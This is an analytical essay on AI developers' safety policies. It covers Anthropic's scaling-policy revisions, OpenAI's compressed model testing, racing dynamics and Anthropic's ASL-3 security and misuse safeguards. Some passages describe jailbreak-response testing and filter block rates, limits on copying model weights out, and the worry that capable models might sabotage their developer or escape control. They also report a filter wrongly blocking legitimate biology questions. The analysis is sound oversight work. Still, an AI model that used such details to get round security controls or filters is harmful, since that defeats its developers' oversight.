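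Anthropic wrote that staff suggestions had been "immensely helpful" and that the policy had become a "powerful rallying point" for many teams. Joseph, who described the workforce as fully committed, is one of the company's managers. Anthropic published the post just before an international AI summit in Seoul, partly to persuade other developers to adopt similar policies, and it had good reason to stress what had gone well. The post included no quotes from employees and no count of suggestions or anonymous reports. The account is plausible, but it is better evidence that the channels existed than that staff trusted them.

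### The lapses of the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic published the results of its first review of its own compliance. It had found a few cases in which it fell short of the letter of the policy, and it judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

- Staff finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said that they had used the extra days to improve the tests.
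- Staff replaced some of the placeholder tests printed in the 2023 policy with others that they thought more accurate. The policy did not make clear where they should record such a change, or whether the policy itself had to change too.
- Some evaluations left out standard ways of getting better answers from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step, or taking the best of several attempts.
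- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, according to the company's fuller list as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

The three-day delay mattered least, though it attracts attention because it is easy to understand. Weak elicitation and the missing buffer were more serious together, because the buffer was meant to make up for what weak elicitation missed.

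In its announcement, Anthropic said that better methods might have produced "slightly better" performance from the models. A member of the stress-testing team responded in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He wrote that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing would probably not have pushed them over. He agreed with the company about the danger but was more critical of the testing. His public correction of the company's tone is also a small sign, independent of management, that Anthropic tolerated criticism.

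Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it was following them.

### How the rules changed

The company published the second version of the RSP on the same day as the review. Anthropic attached a log of the main changes with its reasons for them. These changes gave staff more discretion:

| Subject | 2023 rule | October 2024 rule | Anthropic's reason |
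|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting after fine-tuning | Every three months | After six months of accumulated improvements | Teams were testing often at the expense of testing well |
| Choice of tests | Tests specified in advance, with the board's approval | Staff argue in writing that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best ones change often |
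| Safety margin | A sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts of how much the model will improve | Nobody could yet calculate the right margin |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Up to 1% of the cost of training | Whatever a realistic attacker could manage | Specific methods go out of date |
| Acting autonomously | Succeeding at half of a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours requires ASL-3 | A similar level of ability leads to more tests and faster preparation | Models at that level would not need ASL-3 |
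| ASL-3 safeguards | A list of measures | Goals, with criteria for showing that the company has met them | Safeguards can adapt as knowledge improves |

Anthropic left another loosened rule out of the log. In 2023, Anthropic said that it might relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development being about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. In the 2024 version, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Joseph had described such an exception in May as a last resort. But a careless competitor is much more likely than a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, so the exception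 had become much easier to invoke.

Some of the new rules were stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could automate AI research. It required written reports on abilities and safeguards, had other internal teams criticise them, and promised to share summaries with ordinary staff. It also promised to hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it had followed its procedures.

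### Honest correction or convenient loosening

There is a good case that Anthropic was correcting honest mistakes. It disclosed lapses that outsiders would have struggled to find, whereas the shuttle managers Vaughan studied had adjusted their standard flight by flight, in internal paperwork. Anthropic also gave reasons for most of its changes, and several are persuasive. For example, the old schedule seemed to require staff to finish a round of tests within three months of the last one, although nobody knew in advance how long a round would take.

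Some critics also conceded points. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had accused Anthropic of treating an ASL-3 threshold as a mere warning sign. Another reader found that the 2023 text described the listed tasks only as examples, and the author apologised and withdrew the charge. He also changed his mind about the list of security measures, and now thought that tying a company to particular measures would waste effort when nobody knew which ones would matter.

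One argument on the other side is that Anthropic relaxed or removed the rules behind three of the four lapses. It lengthened the deadline that staff had missed, dropped the buffer they had not established, and stopped specifying in advance the tests whose replacement had caused confusion. It kept a demanding standard only for elicitation, where it asked testers to match a realistic attacker. The elicitation lapse was the most serious, so keeping that standard counts in the company's favour. Even so, a clean record the following year would be weak evidence of better practice, because the other rules had been loosened.

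In May, Anthropic explained that it tried to specify worrying test results in advance because clear commitments help a company resist commercial pressure to relax its standards. It accepted that the thresholds might be crude. Five months later it gave up fixed tests, partly because they could be too cautious. Both positions are reasonable, but the earlier argument counts against the revision, because only fixed tests guard against the people applying the policy relaxing it under commercial pressure.

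SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, made a similar complaint, which a reader quoted in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Its representative had expected the RSP to become more specific as the company learned more, but saw it moving towards "trust us to handle it appropriately". As the post's author pointed out, he overstated how precise the old policy was. The direction of the change is harder to dispute, because in 2023 a model that succeeded at half the tasks needed stronger safeguards, while after October 2024 staff wrote a case for or against stronger safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it was convincing.

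The disclosures look honest, and most of the individual changes look sensible. Together, though, the changes moved decisions from rules fixed in advance to the judgement of executives with a product to sell. This made the policy easier to follow but harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic kept the six-month interval when it revised the policy again in March 2025, so it did not treat the interval as temporary.

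Outside review became more important as the company gained discretion, and people in the discussion disagreed about why there wasn't any. An Anthropic employee wrote that no third party could yet audit a scaling policy, as Joseph had also said in May. Someone from METR replied that METR was short of staff, but that developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. METR could, for example, review a company's testing plan or place an employee inside the company to observe, without repeating all the tests itself. The yearly outside review that Anthropic had promised would cover procedure but not what Anthropic called "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that staff had written the report on a model's abilities and sent it to the right executives, but would not have to say whether its conclusion was correct.

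## Release deadlines and shortened testing, 2024 to spring 2025

Anthropic's engineers planned the Claude 3 training run around its evaluations. For GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images, OpenAI's leaders first chose a launch date in May 2024, and the evaluators had to fit their work into the time left. Competition probably reaches most engineering teams as a deadline. Few engineers have to decide whether beating a rival is worth a weaker test, because whoever set the deadline has already taken rivals into account.

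Once leaders have chosen a launch date, testing is the step most likely to shrink. Evaluators need a version close to the final one, but it tends to arrive late because the people training the model want to keep improving it as long as possible. If managers plan six weeks of testing and the model arrives five weeks late, the evaluators have one week unless the launch moves. A company can't launch without working servers, but it can launch after a rushed evaluation. Few people will notice, because a rushed evaluation produces the same kind of report as a thorough one, and usually the same conclusion.

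### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had published five months earlier. Three people familiar with the work anonymously told the Washington Post, in an article published that July, that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The evaluators ran the tests in a single week, despite complaints from employees.

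A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave a more favourable account. He had realised in April that time would be tight and had told company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time. He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and did not want to repeat it. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, admitted that the launch had been stressful, and said the company would allow more time in future.

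The fallback plan is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it let the company launch something else on the planned date if the results were bad. But the plan depended on a bad result appearing within the week and on the advisers having time to recognise it. Employees expected the model to pass, which makes a short test easier to accept. GPT-4o is only a partial case of decoupling, because the team did run the tests and had a fallback.

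Outsiders could not judge the test results for themselves until 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch, when OpenAI published its account of them in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024).

### The Superalignment team's missing chips

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control future models more capable than themselves, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received close to that much. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

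The promise was vague, which makes the shortfall hard to measure. One source said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or most of it in the fourth year, so in principle OpenAI could have caught up later. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

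No launch depended on the Superalignment team's research, so nobody with a product to ship had a reason to give the team chips. Nick Joseph had argued that making launches depend on safety work solves this problem, and the two OpenAI cases partly support him. The GPT-4o launch did depend on its evaluators' work, and they got executives' attention and a budget, but not enough time.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled for computing power. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. Although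 OpenAI had just squeezed its safety testing into a week, they said it would put more emphasis on rigorously testing the models it was building than on theory about models far in the future.

### Leaving, and being free to say why

More safety staff left over the summer, including another co-founder, John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's count, and it doesn't show why each person left.

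Kahn reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or acknowledged that the ban on criticism existed. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. In Hirschman's terms, the agreements made exit quieter, since an employee could leave in protest but the public would not learn the reason.

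On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind, one current and one former, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using contracts or threats to earned shares to prevent criticism about risk
- give staff an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
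- let staff raise such concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. The complaint is fair from a reader's point of view, since nobody can check an unspecified worry, but the signatories were protesting confidentiality agreements. The details about GPT-4o came out five weeks later from anonymous sources.

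By April 2025, OpenAI's framework let any employee report a suspected violation internally, and the company promised to investigate. The signatories had also wanted a way to report to regulators. More OpenAI staff resigned or wrote letters over safety in 2026.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run evaluations that had once taken months. The article, reprinted in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), drew on eight people familiar with the testing. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. People familiar with the matter blamed the shorter testing on competition from Google, Meta, xAI and others.

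One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A week may be enough to run prepared tests, as the preparedness team had found with GPT-4o, but searching for abilities that nobody has thought to test for takes longer. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This probably explains some of the change, since a team can quickly rerun a test it has already built. It is a less convincing answer to the tester, because automation helps least with dangers that nobody has a test for yet.

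OpenAI had also saved time by limiting some of its safety tests. It had committed to training versions of its models further for dangerous purposes, for example on specialised virology data, and testing what a determined attacker could get out of them. Such tests need outside experts, special data, engineers and computing power. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had run them only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* pointed out that the safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, gave a result of this kind only for GPT-4o. This is the weak elicitation that Joseph worried about at Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the commitment but said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping it. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for such tests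 and that its reports were open about its methods.

OpenAI also ran some safety tests on checkpoints rather than on the models it released, a practice that Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed at Anthropic. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. Only test scores for both versions could show whether that was true. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

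Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, and published one about three weeks later. No one has shown that the testing was also late. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand, but the public could already use the model. The delay was much shorter than OpenAI's with GPT-4o, though in both cases outsiders could examine the evidence for a launch only after it had happened.

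### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

On 15 April 2025, within days of the Financial Times report, OpenAI replaced its 2023 policy. The company explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so its evaluations had to keep pace. Every model covered by the policy would go through automated tests. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, would check those tests periodically or when the Safety Advisory Group asked for them. This is a reasonable way to test frequent small updates, but it also means that a launch normally rests on quick tests unless someone requests a slower study.

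The new policy also covers what happens if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds: High, for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. If another developer develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

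- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that a careless rival makes the world more dangerous and OpenAI's own safeguards less useful. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, a strict filter on OpenAI's model hardly slows him down, but it still blocks some chemists with legitimate questions. Anthropic had written a similar exception into its policy six months earlier, and in 2026 it would use a broader argument about competition when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's exception is stricter in that OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has developed or released such a model, whereas Anthropic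 could use its exception when a rival was about to pass a threshold. But Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it used its exception, and OpenAI did not.

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the removal of persuasion from the dangers the policy covers and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. A safety researcher outside the company disagreed, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and that OpenAI's terms of service could deal with it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards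 work. Without a stated confidence level, outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its safeguards or was still ahead of its rival.

OpenAI's argument is strongest for misuse, where a criminal needs only one unprotected model. It is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, for instance if it escapes its developer's control, because a second poorly controlled model adds a second source of disaster. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also offers less than it seems to, because OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above the least careful developer's, and other companies with the same clause could follow.

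Competitors' behaviour can also affect a launch without anyone invoking the clause. Under OpenAI's policy, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the risk from other companies' models, and those models' safeguards, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The company does not have to announce when this changes a decision. The chief executive or his delegate can also decide without the group, though the board can reverse the decision.

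### A mathematical model of the race

When Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, he wrote that the industry was stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". He said that even a company that wanted to be careful faced rivals who could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

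In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *k*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

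A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so the team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0 and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *d*:

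- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*k*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s* to it, so it gains *d* × *e* × *s*/*k*.
- It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those victories are now less safe by *d*, so it loses *d*/*n*.

The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *k*/(*n* × *e*), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

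When two completely hostile teams race and *k* is 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. The same happens if *k* is 2, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

Surprisingly, safety can fall when two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then maintain a safety level of at most its lead divided by *e*, because at any higher level the follower would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With *k* = 1 and complete enmity, the average lead is one third, so the average safety level falls from a half to a third. Close races are the most dangerous, and real AI companies, which publish benchmark scores with each launch, can usually tell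 how close they are.

The model assumes one race with one prize, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and several of them can profit. It leaves out laws, customers who avoid unsafe products and engineers who refuse to cooperate. Its teams can't make agreements or check on each other, and they understand the danger perfectly, whereas real executives may underrate it. A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), spreads the race over many rounds and treats unsafe development as faster and cheaper, but it assumes that the risk falls only on the developer who takes it.

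*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the idea on people. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all pushed people towards the unsafe option, so risk preference alone did not explain their decisions. This fits Adler's description. But participants played a simple game and endangered only themselves, so the experiment can't show how executives would act with the public at risk.

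*Against racing to AGI (2025)* disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that this view understates the risks of racing, may overrate the prize, and ignores how one side's racing provokes the other. A company that accepted this would have a selfish reason to slow down. The same conclusion is possible in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams take full precautions when they don't much mind losing, so the dispute is largely about how bad it would be to come second.

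### A gate longer than the lead

To calculate the effect of one company's gate, suppose, for illustration, that its model is ready eight weeks before that of a rival with no gate.

| | No gate | Six-week gate | Ten-week gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases | Week 0 | Week 6 | Week 10 |
| Rival releases | Week 8 | Week 8 | Week 8 |
| Result | First by 8 weeks | First by 2 weeks | Second by 2 weeks |
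| Result if the rival has the same gate | First by 8 weeks | First by 8 weeks | First by 8 weeks |

How much a developer loses by waiting through the ten-week gate depends on what it gains by being ahead. If every week of lead brings the same extra benefit, the developer loses that amount for each week of testing, even after its lead runs out. If nearly all the benefit goes to whoever is first, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer loses almost nothing under the six-week gate because it is still ahead, but loses almost all the benefit under the ten-week gate because its lead is gone. Managers who believe in a first-mover prize will therefore accept a gate until it threatens their lead, and then push hard to shorten it.

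They also have to guess how long the lead is. If it is equally likely to be four, eight or twelve weeks, the developer stays first in two cases out of three with the six-week gate, but in only one out of three with the ten-week gate. Nervous managers may press for a shorter test even when the lead is long enough for the full one.

With an eight-week lead, the developer must shorten the ten-week gate by more than two weeks to stay first. It could start on safeguards earlier, or launch a weaker model that its evaluators have already cleared, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-4o if necessary. Cutting the tests is easier because it needs no preparation.

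OpenAI's clause would probably not save the launch. It covers a rival's dangerous model even before release, but the developer would struggle to confirm before the week 8 release that the rival's safeguards were poor. The gate would then have two weeks left, and confirming the facts would take up some of that time. The clause would matter more for the developer's next model, which could start with a lower safeguard requirement.

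If both companies must test for the same minimum period, the eight-week lead stays intact, however long that period is. The day after OpenAI published its new policy, Adler proposed a minimum testing period for the most advanced models in *Clear-Eyed AI*, so that a company would not fall behind by being careful. Two weeks later he argued against relying on companies to compete with each other on safety. A minimum period would also protect each company's evaluators, because the company would have to delay the launch if a model was finished late. But it works only if every serious rival keeps to it, and a company eight weeks behind has the most to gain by breaking it.

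## Anthropic's stricter security and misuse safeguards, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic's engineers had at least a year to prepare ASL-3, the safeguard standard for models that might help a novice make weapons of mass destruction. By comparison, OpenAI's evaluators had a week to test GPT-4o. Three Anthropic teams were already developing ASL-3 in May 2024, and the company first applied it on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Every earlier Anthropic model had needed only the older safeguards, so this was the first time the company acted on its rule that more dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards.

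### A decision made before the test results

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under its older safeguards because the model was far enough below the weapons threshold, but it did somewhat better than its predecessor on test tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if nobody had yet shown that the model needed it. The company wanted the safeguards working before they became compulsory, and it expected their first version to need debugging.

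Opus 4 then did clearly better on the tests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, told TIME that it had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models (Garrison Lovely, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, 2025). The evaluators could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but they had not shown that it had. Anthropic observed that this question takes longer to settle as models get closer to a threshold. A safeguards team that waits for a definite answer will therefore start latest when the danger is most plausible. Anthropic had started work on the safeguards early, so it could release the model while the evaluators were still working.

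Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, presents the step as precautionary, which is only partly right. Anthropic could choose when to prepare, but the RSP required it to apply the standard once its evaluators failed to clear Opus 4. The date this requirement took effect matters because Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before the launch.

### What the controls changed for engineers

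Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls, many of them already common at other security-conscious companies. The approval rule for model weights worked much as the company had planned in 2024, but the system now enforced each step automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs a colleague's approval, and security staff have fewer open permissions to monitor. However, engineers also have to wait for approval, which can delay someone trying to rescue a failed training run at three in the morning if no colleague is awake.

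Changing code also took more steps. In the parts of the codebase that hold weights or security systems, some changes needed extra reviewers, every change needed a cryptographic signature proving who made it, and a named team owned each critical section. Work computers ran only approved programs, a restriction more noticeable to researchers who try new tools every week than to accountants, who may rarely notice it.

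The least familiar control was a limit on how fast data could leave the secure systems where the weights are stored. Weights are very large, so a slow connection makes them take a long time to copy. For example, if a model takes up one terabyte and the network allows ten megabytes a second, copying it would take about 28 hours. At one megabyte a second it would take nearly 12 days, giving security staff longer to notice and block the transfer. The limit also slows engineers moving large files for ordinary reasons, so the company had to find out which systems were sending data out and why. Anthropic reported that tracing this traffic had improved its ability to detect attacks. But it called the limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough to make theft very difficult only "over time".

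For the ASL-3 misuse safeguards, Anthropic staff wrote down which uses were forbidden, which were acceptable but close to forbidden ones, and which were clearly harmless. They had a model generate example conversations of each kind and trained classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were meant to stop someone from getting detailed help over weeks, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

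Inference engineers had to keep this second set of models running alongside the main one and plan for it to fail. If the output filter stops working, the system can either return an error, which annoys customers, or let answers through unchecked. Anthropic considered unchecked answers worse than a period in which a working jailbreak is circulating, and expected such failures to be rare (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). Before product teams offered a model through a new product or allowed a new form of access, such as fine-tuning, the Responsible Scaling Officer now had to consider whether the safeguards would still hold.

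### Fitting the rules to existing habits

Anthropic tried to change working habits without stopping other work, whereas Microsoft had stopped work on Windows so that its engineers could concentrate on security. In 2024 Anthropic's security staff spent a lot of time with other teams, especially researchers, fitting the controls into the tools those teams used and trying not to slow them down. Anthropic also based the approval rule on its habit of peer review, which covered research, communications and finance as well as code.

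Engineers waiting for access approval can't continue that work, and the approver doesn't improve it, whereas engineers waiting for peer review can usually do something else and may get better code as a result. Approvers will therefore be tempted to approve requests without checking them, which would make the rule the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described. Anthropic called the rule "well-received", but engineers may not mind it because nobody applies it strictly. Data on how long engineers wait and how often approvers question requests would be better evidence of adoption than the company's impression.

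Anthropic also used Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files and for small updates to work that a person had already approved. This is a sensible way to save engineers' time, but it may become harder to defend as models improve, because Anthropic worries that models that can do AI research might sabotage the company from inside.

Anthropic had expected the share of its employees doing security work to grow from about 8% in May 2024. Instead, it fell to 5.2% over the next year, when the company introduced its most demanding controls. That was just inside the range that the policy expected ASL-3 to need. The fall does not mean that Anthropic cut its security staff. The company was hiring quickly, and if its total headcount grew by more than 54% over the year, the number of security staff rose. The two counts may also have defined security work differently.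 Still, on these figures, each security employee had about 18 other colleagues to protect, up from 11 or 12 a year earlier.

When Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards, it still allowed some exceptions to its controls and some workarounds. Its next steps included reducing these and better measuring whether staff closed them on time. New controls nearly always need exceptions at first, because some older system will not work with them. Vaughan's account of the shuttle programme suggests tracking how long each exception lasts, which Anthropic was at least planning to do.

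### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic described the extra computing load from the filters as "moderate", based on tests before the launch. It also wrote that the new code-review rules did not significantly slow engineering. Both statements are assurances rather than measurements, and the second covers only one group of controls, leaving out, for example, the time engineers spend waiting for access. Anthropic also does not make clear whether the safeguards delayed the launch of Opus 4.

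Anthropic's misuse team tested a method of responding to new jailbreaks in which a model writes many variations on a known attack and engineers retrain the filter on them. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But the filter also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this.

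Most customers never ask such questions, so these percentages are far higher than the share of all traffic that the filters would wrongly block. A working biologist would notice the wrongful blocks, though. Anthropic let organisations with a legitimate need apply for an exemption, and staff vetted each applicant by hand. This spares biologists some of the disruption but creates work for the staff.

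The same test showed that deployment was the main delay in fixing a jailbreak. Engineers could train a new filter in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, but putting it into the live service could take days. A misuse team that wants to respond faster needs help from the inference engineers more than it needs better training methods.

Anthropic also gave up some protection to keep costs down. The filters it deployed were smaller than the ones outside testers had attacked for thousands of hours, and it aimed to have them block fewer innocent requests. The company acknowledged that the live system might therefore be weaker than those tests implied. In an automated comparison, however, the version prepared for release blocked 98.3% of a collection of earlier attacks, while the older version blocked 93.1%. The comparison used attacks the company already knew about, and people who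 want to get past a filter will look for new ones.

### The standard changes eight days before the launch

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2 of the RSP. The only change it listed affected ASL-3's security requirements for insiders who might use their existing access to steal the weights.

| Possible thief | October 2024 | 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | Covered | Covered |
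| Insider with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Insider who has such access, or can request it for a limited time | Mostly covered | Not covered |
| Insider working for a foreign state | Covered unless highly sophisticated | Not covered |

Anthropic called the people in the third row "sophisticated insiders", but defined them by access rather than skill. Any engineer who can request temporary access under the approval rule therefore falls outside the standard. The rule still applies to these engineers in practice, but the change meant Anthropic no longer had to show that it was highly protected against them.

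Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of danger. For weapons, it feared that many people would use an unprotected model. It thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For models that can automate a junior researcher's work, it mainly feared that the models themselves would sabotage the company, which could happen without anyone stealing them.

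The weapons argument is reasonable but incomplete, since a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unprotected model. Anthropic considered this in its report on the misuse safeguards and judged it unlikely, partly because of its security. The argument about AI research is weaker, because a careless or hostile group could steal such a model to speed up its own research, and because the same security standard would have to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold.

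Critics also objected that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not defend against its employees may not be safe from outsiders. Anthropic's safeguards partly addressed this, since the company still counted attacks on employees' devices among the main threats, and the second person's approval guards against a stolen account as well as a dishonest colleague. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

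Another objection is that the new wording makes it harder for staff to hold the company to its policy. An engineer can easily judge the security by asking how he would steal the weights. An easy answer would have been grounds for a non-compliance report under the old wording, but it no longer is for anyone with access.

Lovely complained mainly about a different promise, Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson first told him that the 2023 text was outdated, and the company later added that the current policy does define the ASL-4 thresholds. It does, but it left the safeguards to a future update. Seven weeks before the launch, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, because it thought the promise added needless complexity. The security team therefore knew roughly when it would need stronger protections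 but not what to build.

### Who counts as an insider

The May wording caused a second dispute six months later. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff can access the machines. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic was protected against spies working for these cloud providers. He argued that the standard required this protection because it covers corporate spies and an "insider" is an Anthropic employee.

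Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 everywhere it ran its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers, but he would not discuss particular partners. His colleague Holden Karnofsky instead thought the scenario was outside the policy after the May change, because he took "insider" to include anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. He cited a US government definition that seemed to support him. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, and none outside Anthropic shared this reading. He estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers had assumed. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

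Habryka has the better case on the wording, because the policy's footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not to authorised access to the weights. He complained that the policy promised something the company was probably not doing, though he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because a company that explained exactly how it protects its weights would be helping thieves, but an auditor could check without publishing the details. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, but that review did not establish whether the finished controls work at every cloud provider.

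Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He also concluded that the policy was probably too detailed, because nobody can know in advance which measures will matter. That is a natural conclusion for people who have to follow the rules, but Habryka could make his case only because the policy was so detailed.

### Did the deadline produce the safeguards or change the standard?

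Anthropic's misuse filters are the best evidence that its responsible scaling policy led the company to build something it would not have built otherwise, or not so soon. The filters use computing power, block some paying customers and bring in no obvious revenue. When Anthropic set its standard for misuse safeguards, almost anyone could find a jailbreak that worked on most dangerous questions. According to the company's own tests, which included attacks by outsiders, this had become much harder by May 2025. Even Lovely, who accused the company of retreating, thought it was keeping most of its commitments and had added substantial protections without being sure it needed them.

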